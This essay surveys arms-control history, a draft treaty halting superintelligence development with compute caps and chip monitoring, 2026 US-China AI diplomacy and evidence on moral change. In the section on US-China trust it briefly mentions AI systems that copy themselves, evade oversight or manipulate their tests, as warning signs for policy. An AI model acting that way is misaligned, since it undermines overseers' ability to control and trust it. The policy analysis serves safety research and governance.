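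Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, made the scheme harsher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He also wanted the scheme to start with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviets would have exposed their secrets before the Americans gave up anything important, and the Americans could then have walked away having lost little. The Soviet counter-proposal shifted the risk to the United States, which would have to destroy its bombs within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

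In December 1946, ten members of the United Nations commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, and the number of warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

The Baruch Plan failed because American and Soviet interests conflicted, particularly over who would be exposed first, even though both governments had publicly proposed to rid the world of atomic weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined because it had more than enough causes. The two powers were at odds around the world and had distrusted each other increasingly since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. Baruch's fight over the veto probably made little difference, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been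 the threat of war.

More encouragingly, Zaidi and Dafoe also find that a proposal that would normally have seemed naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. The public had seen what the bomb did, a terrible war had discredited ordinary politics, governments were already building new international institutions, and scientists had organised themselves to campaign. Support for radical measures can grow quickly under such conditions, though in this case much of it was tenuous or cynical. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against using the outcome to estimate how often such efforts succeed, since this is a single case that one large shock might have changed. They also note that AI differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies lead its development, its strategic value has no obvious point at which it levels off, and governments may have to act before its dangers produce a visible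 catastrophe.

### Membership without compliance

Some of the Baruch Plan's ideas outlived it. Los Alamos National Laboratory sees a legacy in nuclear safeguards, the inspections meant to keep civilian nuclear material out of bombs. These inspections became part of a much less ambitious agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members renounced nuclear weapons and got access to civilian nuclear technology.

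In all, 191 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons. There are still far fewer nuclear states than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 would exist by the 1970s. It is uncertain how much of the difference is due to the treaty, because many countries able to build nuclear weapons were also protected by an ally's.

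The treaty succeeded as far as it did because it served the interests of the states that already had weapons, and because inspectors could check much of it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the plants which make fissile material are large, few and slow, while turning that material into a weapon is a small job that could be done at many military bases. A ban on producing the material therefore needs far less intrusive inspection than a ban on assembling bombs.

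Their theory is that inspections under an arms agreement must reveal enough about each side for the other to trust that it would catch cheating, but not so much that the other gains a military advantage. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions, and the parties go on arming even though a deal would leave each of them better off. This explains which weapons the great powers managed to limit between the world wars. Spies and newspapers could follow a battleship through its years of construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have needed them, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, and the inspections would have exposed weaknesses that Britain wanted to hide.

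Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but concealed much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he feared, with some reason, for his own safety. The office that had hidden his weapons also protected him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

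The Biological Weapons Convention avoided this difficulty by having no inspectors. It opened for signature in April 1972, came into force in March 1975, and has nearly 190 members. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped sponsor the treaty, but in the years after signing, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government admitted the programme only in 1992.

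Biological weapons were easy to renounce on paper. They act slowly and unpredictably on a battlefield, and the United States, which had nuclear weapons anyway, had given up its own programme in 1969. Widespread revulsion at poison and disease also helped. The Biological Weapons Convention then failed to restrain the Soviet Union because it lacked verification, though secrecy alone can't explain why Soviet leaders wanted the weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the convention as a warning for agreements on military AI, where compliance would also be hard to observe.

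Verification requirements are rare outside nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear arms control agreements with such requirements, but only two major ones in other areas since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and an abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Good verification also does not keep an agreement in force once the politics change. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces and included inspections, expired in February 2026.

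Scharre and Lamberth nevertheless count the modern ban on biological weapons among the most successful arms agreements, because most states have kept to it. Compliance by most states is a reasonable standard for a weapon whose harm grows with the number of armies that use it, but it would be a poor one for a technology that a single violator could use to cause a global catastrophe.

### Substitutes for a chemical, and no substitute for an embryo

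The Montreal Protocol has the best record of the large environmental treaties. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987, it came into force in January 1989, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Its members have phased out about 98 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. Trade restrictions and payments drew countries in, but they would have achieved much less without affordable substitutes for the chemicals, which let governments protect the ozone layer while their citizens kept their refrigerators.

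The original protocol required only a 50 percent cut in the main chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990, as the science became clearer and the substitutes improved, governments tightened it to require a full phase-out. If negotiators had insisted on a complete ban in 1987, they might have got no treaty. This gradual approach suits a harm that accumulates over decades.

Governments began much closer to agreement on human cloning, but achieved less. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning a human being to birth, a practice that hardly any government defended. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the ban to cover cloning embryos for medical research as well. Britain, China and others, which allowed such research, refused. In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly shelved the matter by 80 votes to 79. In March 2005 the Assembly adopted a nonbinding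 declaration against all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

The cloning treaty failed mainly because of a disagreement over values, although countries with biotechnology industries also had money at stake. People who regard an embryo as a human life could not leave research cloning for later, and neither inspections nor an affordable substitute could have resolved their objection. Governments were close to agreeing on a narrow ban on cloning babies, but they lost that agreement by tying the ban to a dispute about the moral status of embryos. Even so, nobody is known to have cloned a baby. National laws, the obvious medical danger and a lack of demand have so far been enough to prevent it without a treaty.

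### How long treaties take

A plan can also fail because the agreement comes after the technology. These are the dates for some of the best-known treaties on weapons and the environment.

| Treaty | Talks or first formal proposal | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1961 | July 1968 | March 1970 |
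| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | April 1972 | March 1975 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force |

The five treaties in force took from about two years to about seventeen, with a median between six and seven. These are famous treaties that negotiators finished, so the typical proposal probably does worse. The durations also depend on the starting date chosen. Chemists published the theory of ozone depletion in 1974, thirteen years before the Montreal Protocol.

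Governments can agree quickly once the obstacle to a treaty is gone. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks, after years of deadlock over inspections. They did it by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. Nuclear testing continued underground for decades.

The rule for bringing a treaty into force can also matter a great deal. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications, from countries accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by all 44 named states, and several still have not ratified it thirty years after it opened for signature. Nearly every country has stopped testing anyway, which fits Hoffman's finding that any effect a treaty has may come well before it enters into force.

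### How the choice of cases drives the answer

Estimating a probability from this history requires a reference class, a set of past cases judged to be of the same kind. For small classes, a simple formula is Laplace's rule, which says that if something has happened k times in n comparable attempts, the chance that it happens next time is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely before looking at the cases. Under this rule, three failures in three attempts do not imply that success is impossible.

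A narrow reference class for a worldwide halt on superintelligence would contain attempts to get all the leading powers to give up a decisive technology before any of them had it. A wider class would contain attempts to keep the leading powers from adopting any new weapon, or from putting weapons in a new place, before they came to depend on doing so.

| Attempt | Date | Outcome | In the narrow class? |
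|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from the air | 1899 | Failed | Yes |
| Shells filled with poison gas | 1899 | Failed | No |
| Atomic bomb | 1944–1946 | Failed | Yes |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1949–1952 | Failed | Yes |
| Military bases in Antarctica | 1959 | Has held | No |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon | 1967 | Has held | No |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed | 1971 | Has held | No |
| Changing the environment as a weapon | 1977 | Has held | No |
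| Lasers designed to blind people permanently | 1995 | Has held | No |

The narrow class has no successes in three attempts, so Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a 1/5, or 20 percent, chance of success. The wider class has five successes in nine attempts, which gives 6/11, or about 55 percent. Using the wider class therefore nearly triples the estimate.

Even the narrow class involves judgement calls. The Hague conference of 1899 adopted a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and several great powers declined to renew it in 1907, after aeroplanes had begun to fly. Bohr proposed talks on the atomic bomb before anyone had one, but the United States had it by the time of the Baruch Plan. Scientists advising the American government proposed renouncing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but the government never made that offer to the Soviet Union. A stricter reader might exclude one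 or two of these cases, which would raise the estimate, because Laplace's rule gives 1/3 after a single failure and 1/2 with no cases. Most of the 20 percent therefore comes from the formula's starting assumption. A common alternative with a different starting assumption, (k + ½)/(n + 1), gives 12.5 percent for the same three failures.

The wider class has the opposite weakness. It leaves out forgotten proposals. If diplomats proposed ten more bans that came to nothing, the class has five successes in nineteen attempts, and the estimate falls from 55 to 29 percent.

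A more serious objection is that the wider class mixes things governments badly wanted with things they could easily do without. Scharre and Lamberth find that a weapon's military value is the most important factor in whether states will restrain it. They note that bans on arming remote places succeeded only where the line was clear and states had little military reason to cross it. The ban on blinding lasers fits this pattern, since armies could still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. None of the five successes required a leading power to give up something it thought might decide a war. The narrow class is therefore the better guide for a technology that governments see as decisive, even though it has so few cases.

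Whether they would see superintelligence that way depends on whether they expect to control it. The record contains no weapon that every leading power expected to kill its own citizens. Such beliefs can also change late. Scharre and Lamberth observe that states did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until someone had used them.

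## An international halt on superintelligence as a test case

None of the bans that lasted required a leading power to give up something it thought might decide a war. A halt agreement would require that, unless governments came to see superintelligence as a danger to whoever builds it. Scher and colleagues published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They describe many of its numbers as guesses that negotiators would revise.

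### What governments would sign

Training an AI system takes an enormous number of small arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Each step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total roughly measures the size of a training run. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so they limit the number of FLOPs used in training instead.

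| Training run | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, with written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is below the training compute of frontier models in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another above the limit, except in approved cases such as medical systems.

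Inspectors can enforce a limit on computation only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so small owners could keep their chips without a practical way to break the ban. Governments would also track new chips from the factory. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine needed to produce them.

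The agreement would also have to restrict research, because better methods achieve the same result with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. A run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would then achieve what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, and the 16 chips would finish in a week instead of two years. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient general-purpose training, better AI chips, and ways to train a model across scattered sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would still be allowed.

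Research is the hardest part of a halt to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice if any disappear into secret work. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unobserved.

States outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If any state, member or not, seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression if it was proportionate. The cited precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, both against a state much weaker than its attackers.

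At first the United States and China would be the only members of the governing council, which would act only by consensus. Inspecting a suspicious undeclared site would need the council's approval, so either power could veto an inspection on its own territory. Verification would then depend heavily on each country's spies and satellites, which under the draft would operate alongside the official inspectors.

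### How many governments matter

How many governments have to agree depends on how long the halt must last. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that other countries would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and in a couple of years if China stopped too. Catching up might take longer, since companies that are behind learn from the leaders' products and publications, and might slow down once they had nothing new to learn from. But a halt lasting decades would have to cover everyone who could catch up in that time.

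The plan would fail if either the United States or China refused to join. The next most important participants are the governments that control the chip supply, especially those of the Netherlands and Taiwan. Including Taiwan is awkward because China claims it as its territory. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement.

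The decisive coalition might thus be only a handful of governments, even though the halt has to cover the whole world. Countries with neither an AI industry nor chip factories would only have to accept it. But anyone can download many existing models and build on them, and if the computation needed to build dangerous systems keeps falling, more countries will be able to build them. A coalition that would be enough in 2026 could then be too small by 2030.

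### Fear without trust

These governments could agree to a halt without agreeing on what AI is for. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, doubts that Washington and Beijing will soon agree on privacy, censorship, military use or the values AI should serve. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks they need only "agreement on catastrophe". Neither government gains if it loses control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or help someone make a biological weapon.

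Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. If those signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. Verification would have to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that complying was in each government's own interest.

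In a simple model of this condition, a government that cheats gains G if it succeeds and loses L if the other governments catch it in time, which they do with probability p. It expects to lose by cheating when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, or equivalently when p is greater than G/(G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, the other governments need to catch more than half of all attempts. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need to catch more than 90 percent.

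A leader who expects superintelligence to bring world dominance will see the gain from cheating, G, as so large that no realistic inspection could deter it. If the same leader expects superintelligence to kill everyone, G is negative and cheating is pointless even without inspection. Inspection can substitute for trust between the two governments but not fully for fear of the technology, so the halt that Scher and colleagues propose depends mainly on leaders coming to share that fear.

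Sceptics doubt that the fear is strong enough to outweigh the competition. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who accepts that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe. She thinks aggressive joint action is very difficult, however, because both also value AI as a way to compete with each other. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". Two governments that fear the same disaster can also disagree about how close it is, or each can think that only the other's engineers are careless.

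Inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating without giving away military secrets, a difficulty Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control. AI data centres may hold many such secrets. The draft allows for less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues admit that other members may find this unfair.

Scher and colleagues also reject waiting for warning signs. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so a halt triggered by indicators may come too late. Wagman tries to allow for this by choosing early indicators. Governments would have to do less at first under her plan, since they would not have to stop anything immediately. But they would have to agree on what the evidence meant when stopping had already become expensive, whereas inspectors enforcing a fixed cap would only have to count.

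### An early start and no end date

The timing of a halt matters because the draft relies on distinguishing training new models from running old ones. Inspectors can check fairly easily whether a data centre is training a model, since training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. They would find it much harder to tell whether an existing model was doing forbidden research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. But by September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, was citing accelerating AI-assisted AI development as a reason to slow down. A halt that began now would probably need closer monitoring of how people use existing models than the draft provides.

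The agreement would last indefinitely, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades. Any member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips, and it would still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. The council might be able to enforce this against a small country, but enforcing it against the United States or China would mean one nuclear power threatening to bomb another's data centres. Scher and colleagues mention stronger precautions, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

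The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 also sets no end date. Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people signed it. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably. The draft has similar conditions for ending the halt, including a record of success over several years and established agreement that methods for controlling superintelligence work.

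Most strategies that depend on consensus fail if people keep disagreeing, but under the Statement, disagreement would prolong the halt. Once the prohibition was in force, the burden of convincing others would fall on those who wanted to resume, not on those who think superintelligence is unsafe. Provided nobody left, governments would need to agree to the halt only once, perhaps during a short period of alarm like the one after Hiroshima.

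That condition is demanding. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two governments has a 10 percent chance each year of wanting to resume, independently of the other and of earlier years. If both must agree to end the halt, the chance of it ending is 1 percent a year, and it lasts a hundred years on average. If either can end it by leaving, the chance is 19 percent a year, and it lasts about five years on average. Governments don't form new opinions independently each year, but the example shows why the rule for leaving matters as much as the rule for lifting the halt. A government that thinks the halt has become pointless and can't persuade the others has a strong reason to leave.

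The approach to lifting the halt also favours caution. Waiting too long delays benefits such as medical advances that might have saved many lives, but resuming too early could be fatal. People who think the risk is small will find this trade-off unattractive, and every country that would have to join has such people.

"Broad scientific consensus" doesn't require unanimity, but someone would have to decide when scientists had reached it. Under the draft, the United States and China would in effect decide, since the council can change the agreement only by consensus. Public support is harder to judge, because it partly depends on what people want from the future. Scher and colleagues add that leaders might want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before ending the halt. Governments could therefore start a halt without sharing values but later need something closer to shared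 values to end it.

### Oppression and defence

Scher and colleagues admit that a system for tracking chips and interviewing scientists could be useful to a dictator, but they think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They also propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers and control by more than one country.

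The draft is less intrusive than Bostrom's plan to watch everyone, since it concentrates on data centres, chip factories and a small profession. But their comparison with a world without a halt is strongest for someone who expects a single company to get far ahead. If several competing companies and governments had similarly powerful systems, power might be less concentrated without a halt than they suppose. The draft would also give two governments, one of them already authoritarian, a veto over all advanced AI training worldwide.

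Another alternative is to let AI advance while strengthening defences against it. Scher and colleagues argue that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may always be cheaper than the defence. Even where defence eventually becomes stronger, as it might in computer security, attackers could have the advantage for a dangerous period. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be too hard to defend against. This is a judgement about inventions that don't exist yet, and people who have more confidence in adaptation can reasonably give it less weight.

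### Where things stand in December 2026

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist. In mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. They believe this would change if leaders understood the danger, and they sketch a six-stage path that governments could begin before then.

1. The United States and China declare some uses of AI off limits and begin sharing information.
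2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to solve the safety problems.
6. The world builds superintelligence under supervision.

China and the United States have taken some of the early steps since May 2026, when both endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability" at a summit in Beijing. Liu (2026) compared the two official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that the governments meant different things by the term.

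When President Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. They named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump prefers that term for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count. Shortly before the November talks, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

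Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported his statement afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. These measures belong to the first two stages. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and nothing resembling the third stage has begun.

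The two leaders also described their aims differently. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would not allow regulation to stifle it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, says he opposes "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposes "globalist" regulation. The second wording would leave more room for national rules, but either position would rule out a worldwide halt.

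Chips are another source of conflict. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The draft would use control over the same supply chain to enforce a halt that China had helped to design. Using that control against China now could make such a halt harder to achieve later. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. A separate Chinese supply chain would give inspectors more factories to watch and leave the coalition with less to withhold.

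The United Nations has so far mainly hosted discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, neither of which can bind governments. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on the risks. The panel could one day help show whether scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, but the Security Council could not impose a halt on the United States or China, because both have a veto.

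The heads of AI companies have also called for restraint, though not for the halt that Scher and colleagues want. In September 2026 Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier". According to Wagman, it would begin inside the leading companies, extend to agreements among companies and governments, and finally cover the whole world, including China. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Wagman objects that these evaluators could not tell Washington whether Beijing was complying, or tell Beijing whether an American laboratory had secretly continued its work. According to ABC News, Amodei himself warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

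ABC News reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, slowed his company's development in the same month and said that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. OpenAI then urged governments and critical infrastructure operators to set up secure channels for sharing warnings about threats. Voluntary slowdowns are easier to start than a treaty, but a company can end its own as soon as it thinks a rival is getting too far ahead.

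## What the record of changes in moral values shows

A halt mainly needs agreement on action, but CEV, the long reflection and moral enhancement all depend on values converging or improving. The history of moral change gives some idea of how far and how quickly the world's values move on their own.

### Belief, norms, law and practice

Moral change may mean a change in private beliefs, in what people will tolerate in public, in the law, or in behavior. These changes happen at different speeds and not always in the same order.

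Laws, private beliefs and behaviour can change at different times. In 1965 the British Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder, although most of the public wanted to keep it. The British Social Attitudes survey didn't find support below half until 2014, about fifty years later. With slavery, beliefs changed before behaviour did. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes how eighteenth-century Britons who learned about the slave trade were horrified and then did nothing. He compares them with people today who know that meat production is cruel but eat meat anyway, and he thinks it is unusual for people to act on their moral views. In Brazil, the law changed before behaviour did. The country banned the import of slaves in 1831, but traders landed hundreds of thousands more before the government began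 to enforce the ban in 1850.

We can therefore learn little about what governments will do from opinion surveys, or about what people believe from laws. Changes in law and practice can be enough for a plan that relies on inspectors, but a plan that relies on people restraining themselves when nobody is watching needs them to believe in it.

### Forty years of surveys

The best worldwide evidence about belief comes from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. They used 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds, such as whether divorce is justifiable and whether children should learn obedience. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each country. For each round, they then calculated the standard deviation of the country averages,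 which rises when countries' average answers become more different.

*Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) reports that the spread between countries' answers grew by 28 percent across 40 survey questions. Countries moved apart on 27 of them. The spread grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on obedience in children. Most of the divergence arose because rich Western countries grew more tolerant while opinion in Asia and Africa stayed much the same, but some countries moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people naming obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

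The values of neighbouring countries became more alike over the same period. Jackson and Medvedev estimated how well geographic closeness predicts similar values, after allowing for differences in wealth, religion and politics. The standardised effect rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh.

The survey has added countries over the years, which could make values seem to diverge when they haven't. But the trend also appears among the 18 countries that took part in at least five rounds. Another check used 33 countries with data for three successive decades and found that values moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no significant change after that.

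Even a real divergence can be a stage on the way to agreement. Suppose each of 100 countries either accepts a value, scored as 1, or rejects it, scored as 0. The standard deviation is 0.3 when 10 countries accept the value, 0.5 when 50 do, and 0.3 again when 90 do. Disagreement over a value that every country eventually accepts would therefore grow until half of them had accepted it. In the early 1980s most survey respondents condemned homosexuality, so countries could not differ much about it. One would expect the recent levelling off either halfway through a worldwide change or after a permanent split.

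Long argument within one country doesn't reliably end disagreement either. In *Endogenous Partitions*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) sorted Americans into the two groups that best captured their differences in values. The groups were about as far apart in 2017 as in 1981, and religion and social capital still accounted for the main divisions. But the political parties had come to match the groups more closely.

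### The modernization thesis

In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel gave the best-known reason to expect other countries to follow the West. They argue that people who grow up safe and prosperous care more about freedom and self-expression, and largely keep those values for life. Once a society becomes safe and prosperous, its values therefore shift as older generations die. In surveys of 81 societies, they found large differences in values between young and old in rich countries, but hardly any in poor countries without sustained growth. People also didn't become more traditional as they aged, which suggests that the differences came from their upbringing.

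Even if this is right, it doesn't predict a worldwide consensus. Inglehart and Welzel themselves wrote that the world "is not becoming homogeneous", because a society's religious and political past continues to shape its values. Rich and poor countries could move in the same direction for a century without the gap between them closing. The process can also reverse, since people who feel their survival is threatened tend to become more authoritarian.

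Generational replacement is also slow. Suppose that adults live for 60 years after their values have formed, and that 30 percent of the oldest adults hold some value, compared with 70 percent of each new generation. Each year, new adults replace about one-sixtieth of the adult population, and they are 40 percentage points more likely to hold the value than the people they replace. Support therefore rises by about 0.7 points a year, or less than 7 points in a decade.

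In *Why the Future Is Democratic*, Welzel (2021) makes the bolder claim that "emancipative" values, such as support for gender equality, free speech and reproductive freedom, are rising in every region, though at different rates. His critics replied with *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted*. Its *Online Appendix* (2022) compares the first and latest surveys in 29 countries that were not fully free in 1995. Their average score for emancipative values, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.35 to 0.36. Colombia's score rose by 0.14 and Bangladesh's fell by 0.09.

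The two sides differ so much because Welzel estimated many of his figures instead of taking them directly from surveys. If young people in a recent survey are more liberal than old people, he assumes that the whole country was less liberal in the past. According to his critics, he also added an automatic increase for each passing year, so his method would produce a rising trend from almost any data. It implies that attitudes in Rwanda became more liberal during the 1990s, the decade of the genocide. Welzel's assumption that people keep the values of their youth is reasonable, but if it held in these 29 countries, repeated surveys should have shown more of the change by now. The critics' figures are the better evidence about the recent past, but they can't rule out a later rise in countries that have only just become rich.

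Wealth may even widen some differences. Talhelm argues that modernization gives people the means to live by the values they already have. In China, regions that historically grew rice, which required villagers to share irrigation and labour, have a more collectivist culture than wheat regions. Between 1982 and 2020, as China's income per person grew about a hundredfold, the correlation between rice farming and collectivist living arrangements, such as three generations sharing a home, rose from 0.18 to 0.38. But China has only about thirty provinces, so chance could account for some of the rise.

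Values have converged in some places. Akaliyski and Welzel (*Clashing Values*, 2020) found that the formerly communist countries that joined the European Union moved towards Western values between 1990 and 2014, while a new cultural divide opened elsewhere in Europe. But these countries had chosen to join, and the Union required democratic institutions for entry. A worldwide plan would also have to win over countries that define themselves against the West.

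### How the world abolished slavery

The rejection of slavery is the closest the world has come to a moral consensus. Every country has abolished it in law and no government defends it, but reaching that point took almost two centuries.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1787 | Campaigners in London found a society to abolish the slave trade |
| 1807 | Britain bans its slave trade |
| 1833 | Britain passes a law ending slavery in most of its empire |
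| 1865 | The United States abolishes slavery |
| 1888 | Brazil abolishes slavery |
| 1962 | Saudi Arabia abolishes slavery |
| 1981 | Mauritania becomes the last country to abolish slavery |

Quakers, a Christian group that opposed violence and was uneasy about wealth, formed the core of the British abolition movement. Brown argues that the American Revolution gave them an opportunity, because each side blamed the other for slavery and so made it a political issue. He adds that nearly every abolitionist had another purpose that mattered at least as much to them, such as renewing their religion or defending the empire's reputation. The abolitionists thus agreed on what to do, but for different reasons. Many also expected slavery to wither once the slave trade stopped, but it didn't, and they needed another campaign to end it.

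Britain then pushed abolition on other countries. After defeating Napoleon in 1815, it was the world's strongest power, and it used diplomacy and its navy to make Portugal, France and the Netherlands give up the slave trade. Brazil began to enforce its own ban in 1850 after British warships had seized slave ships in its harbours. Brown even claims that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force. Haiti is an exception, since its enslaved people freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791. France also abolished slavery in its colonies before Britain did, in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802 and it lasted until 1848.

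About 190 countries now prohibit slavery, but they did not all reach that conclusion independently. If British pressure explains most of the later abolitions, those abolitions are poor evidence that societies tend to reach the same moral conclusion on their own.

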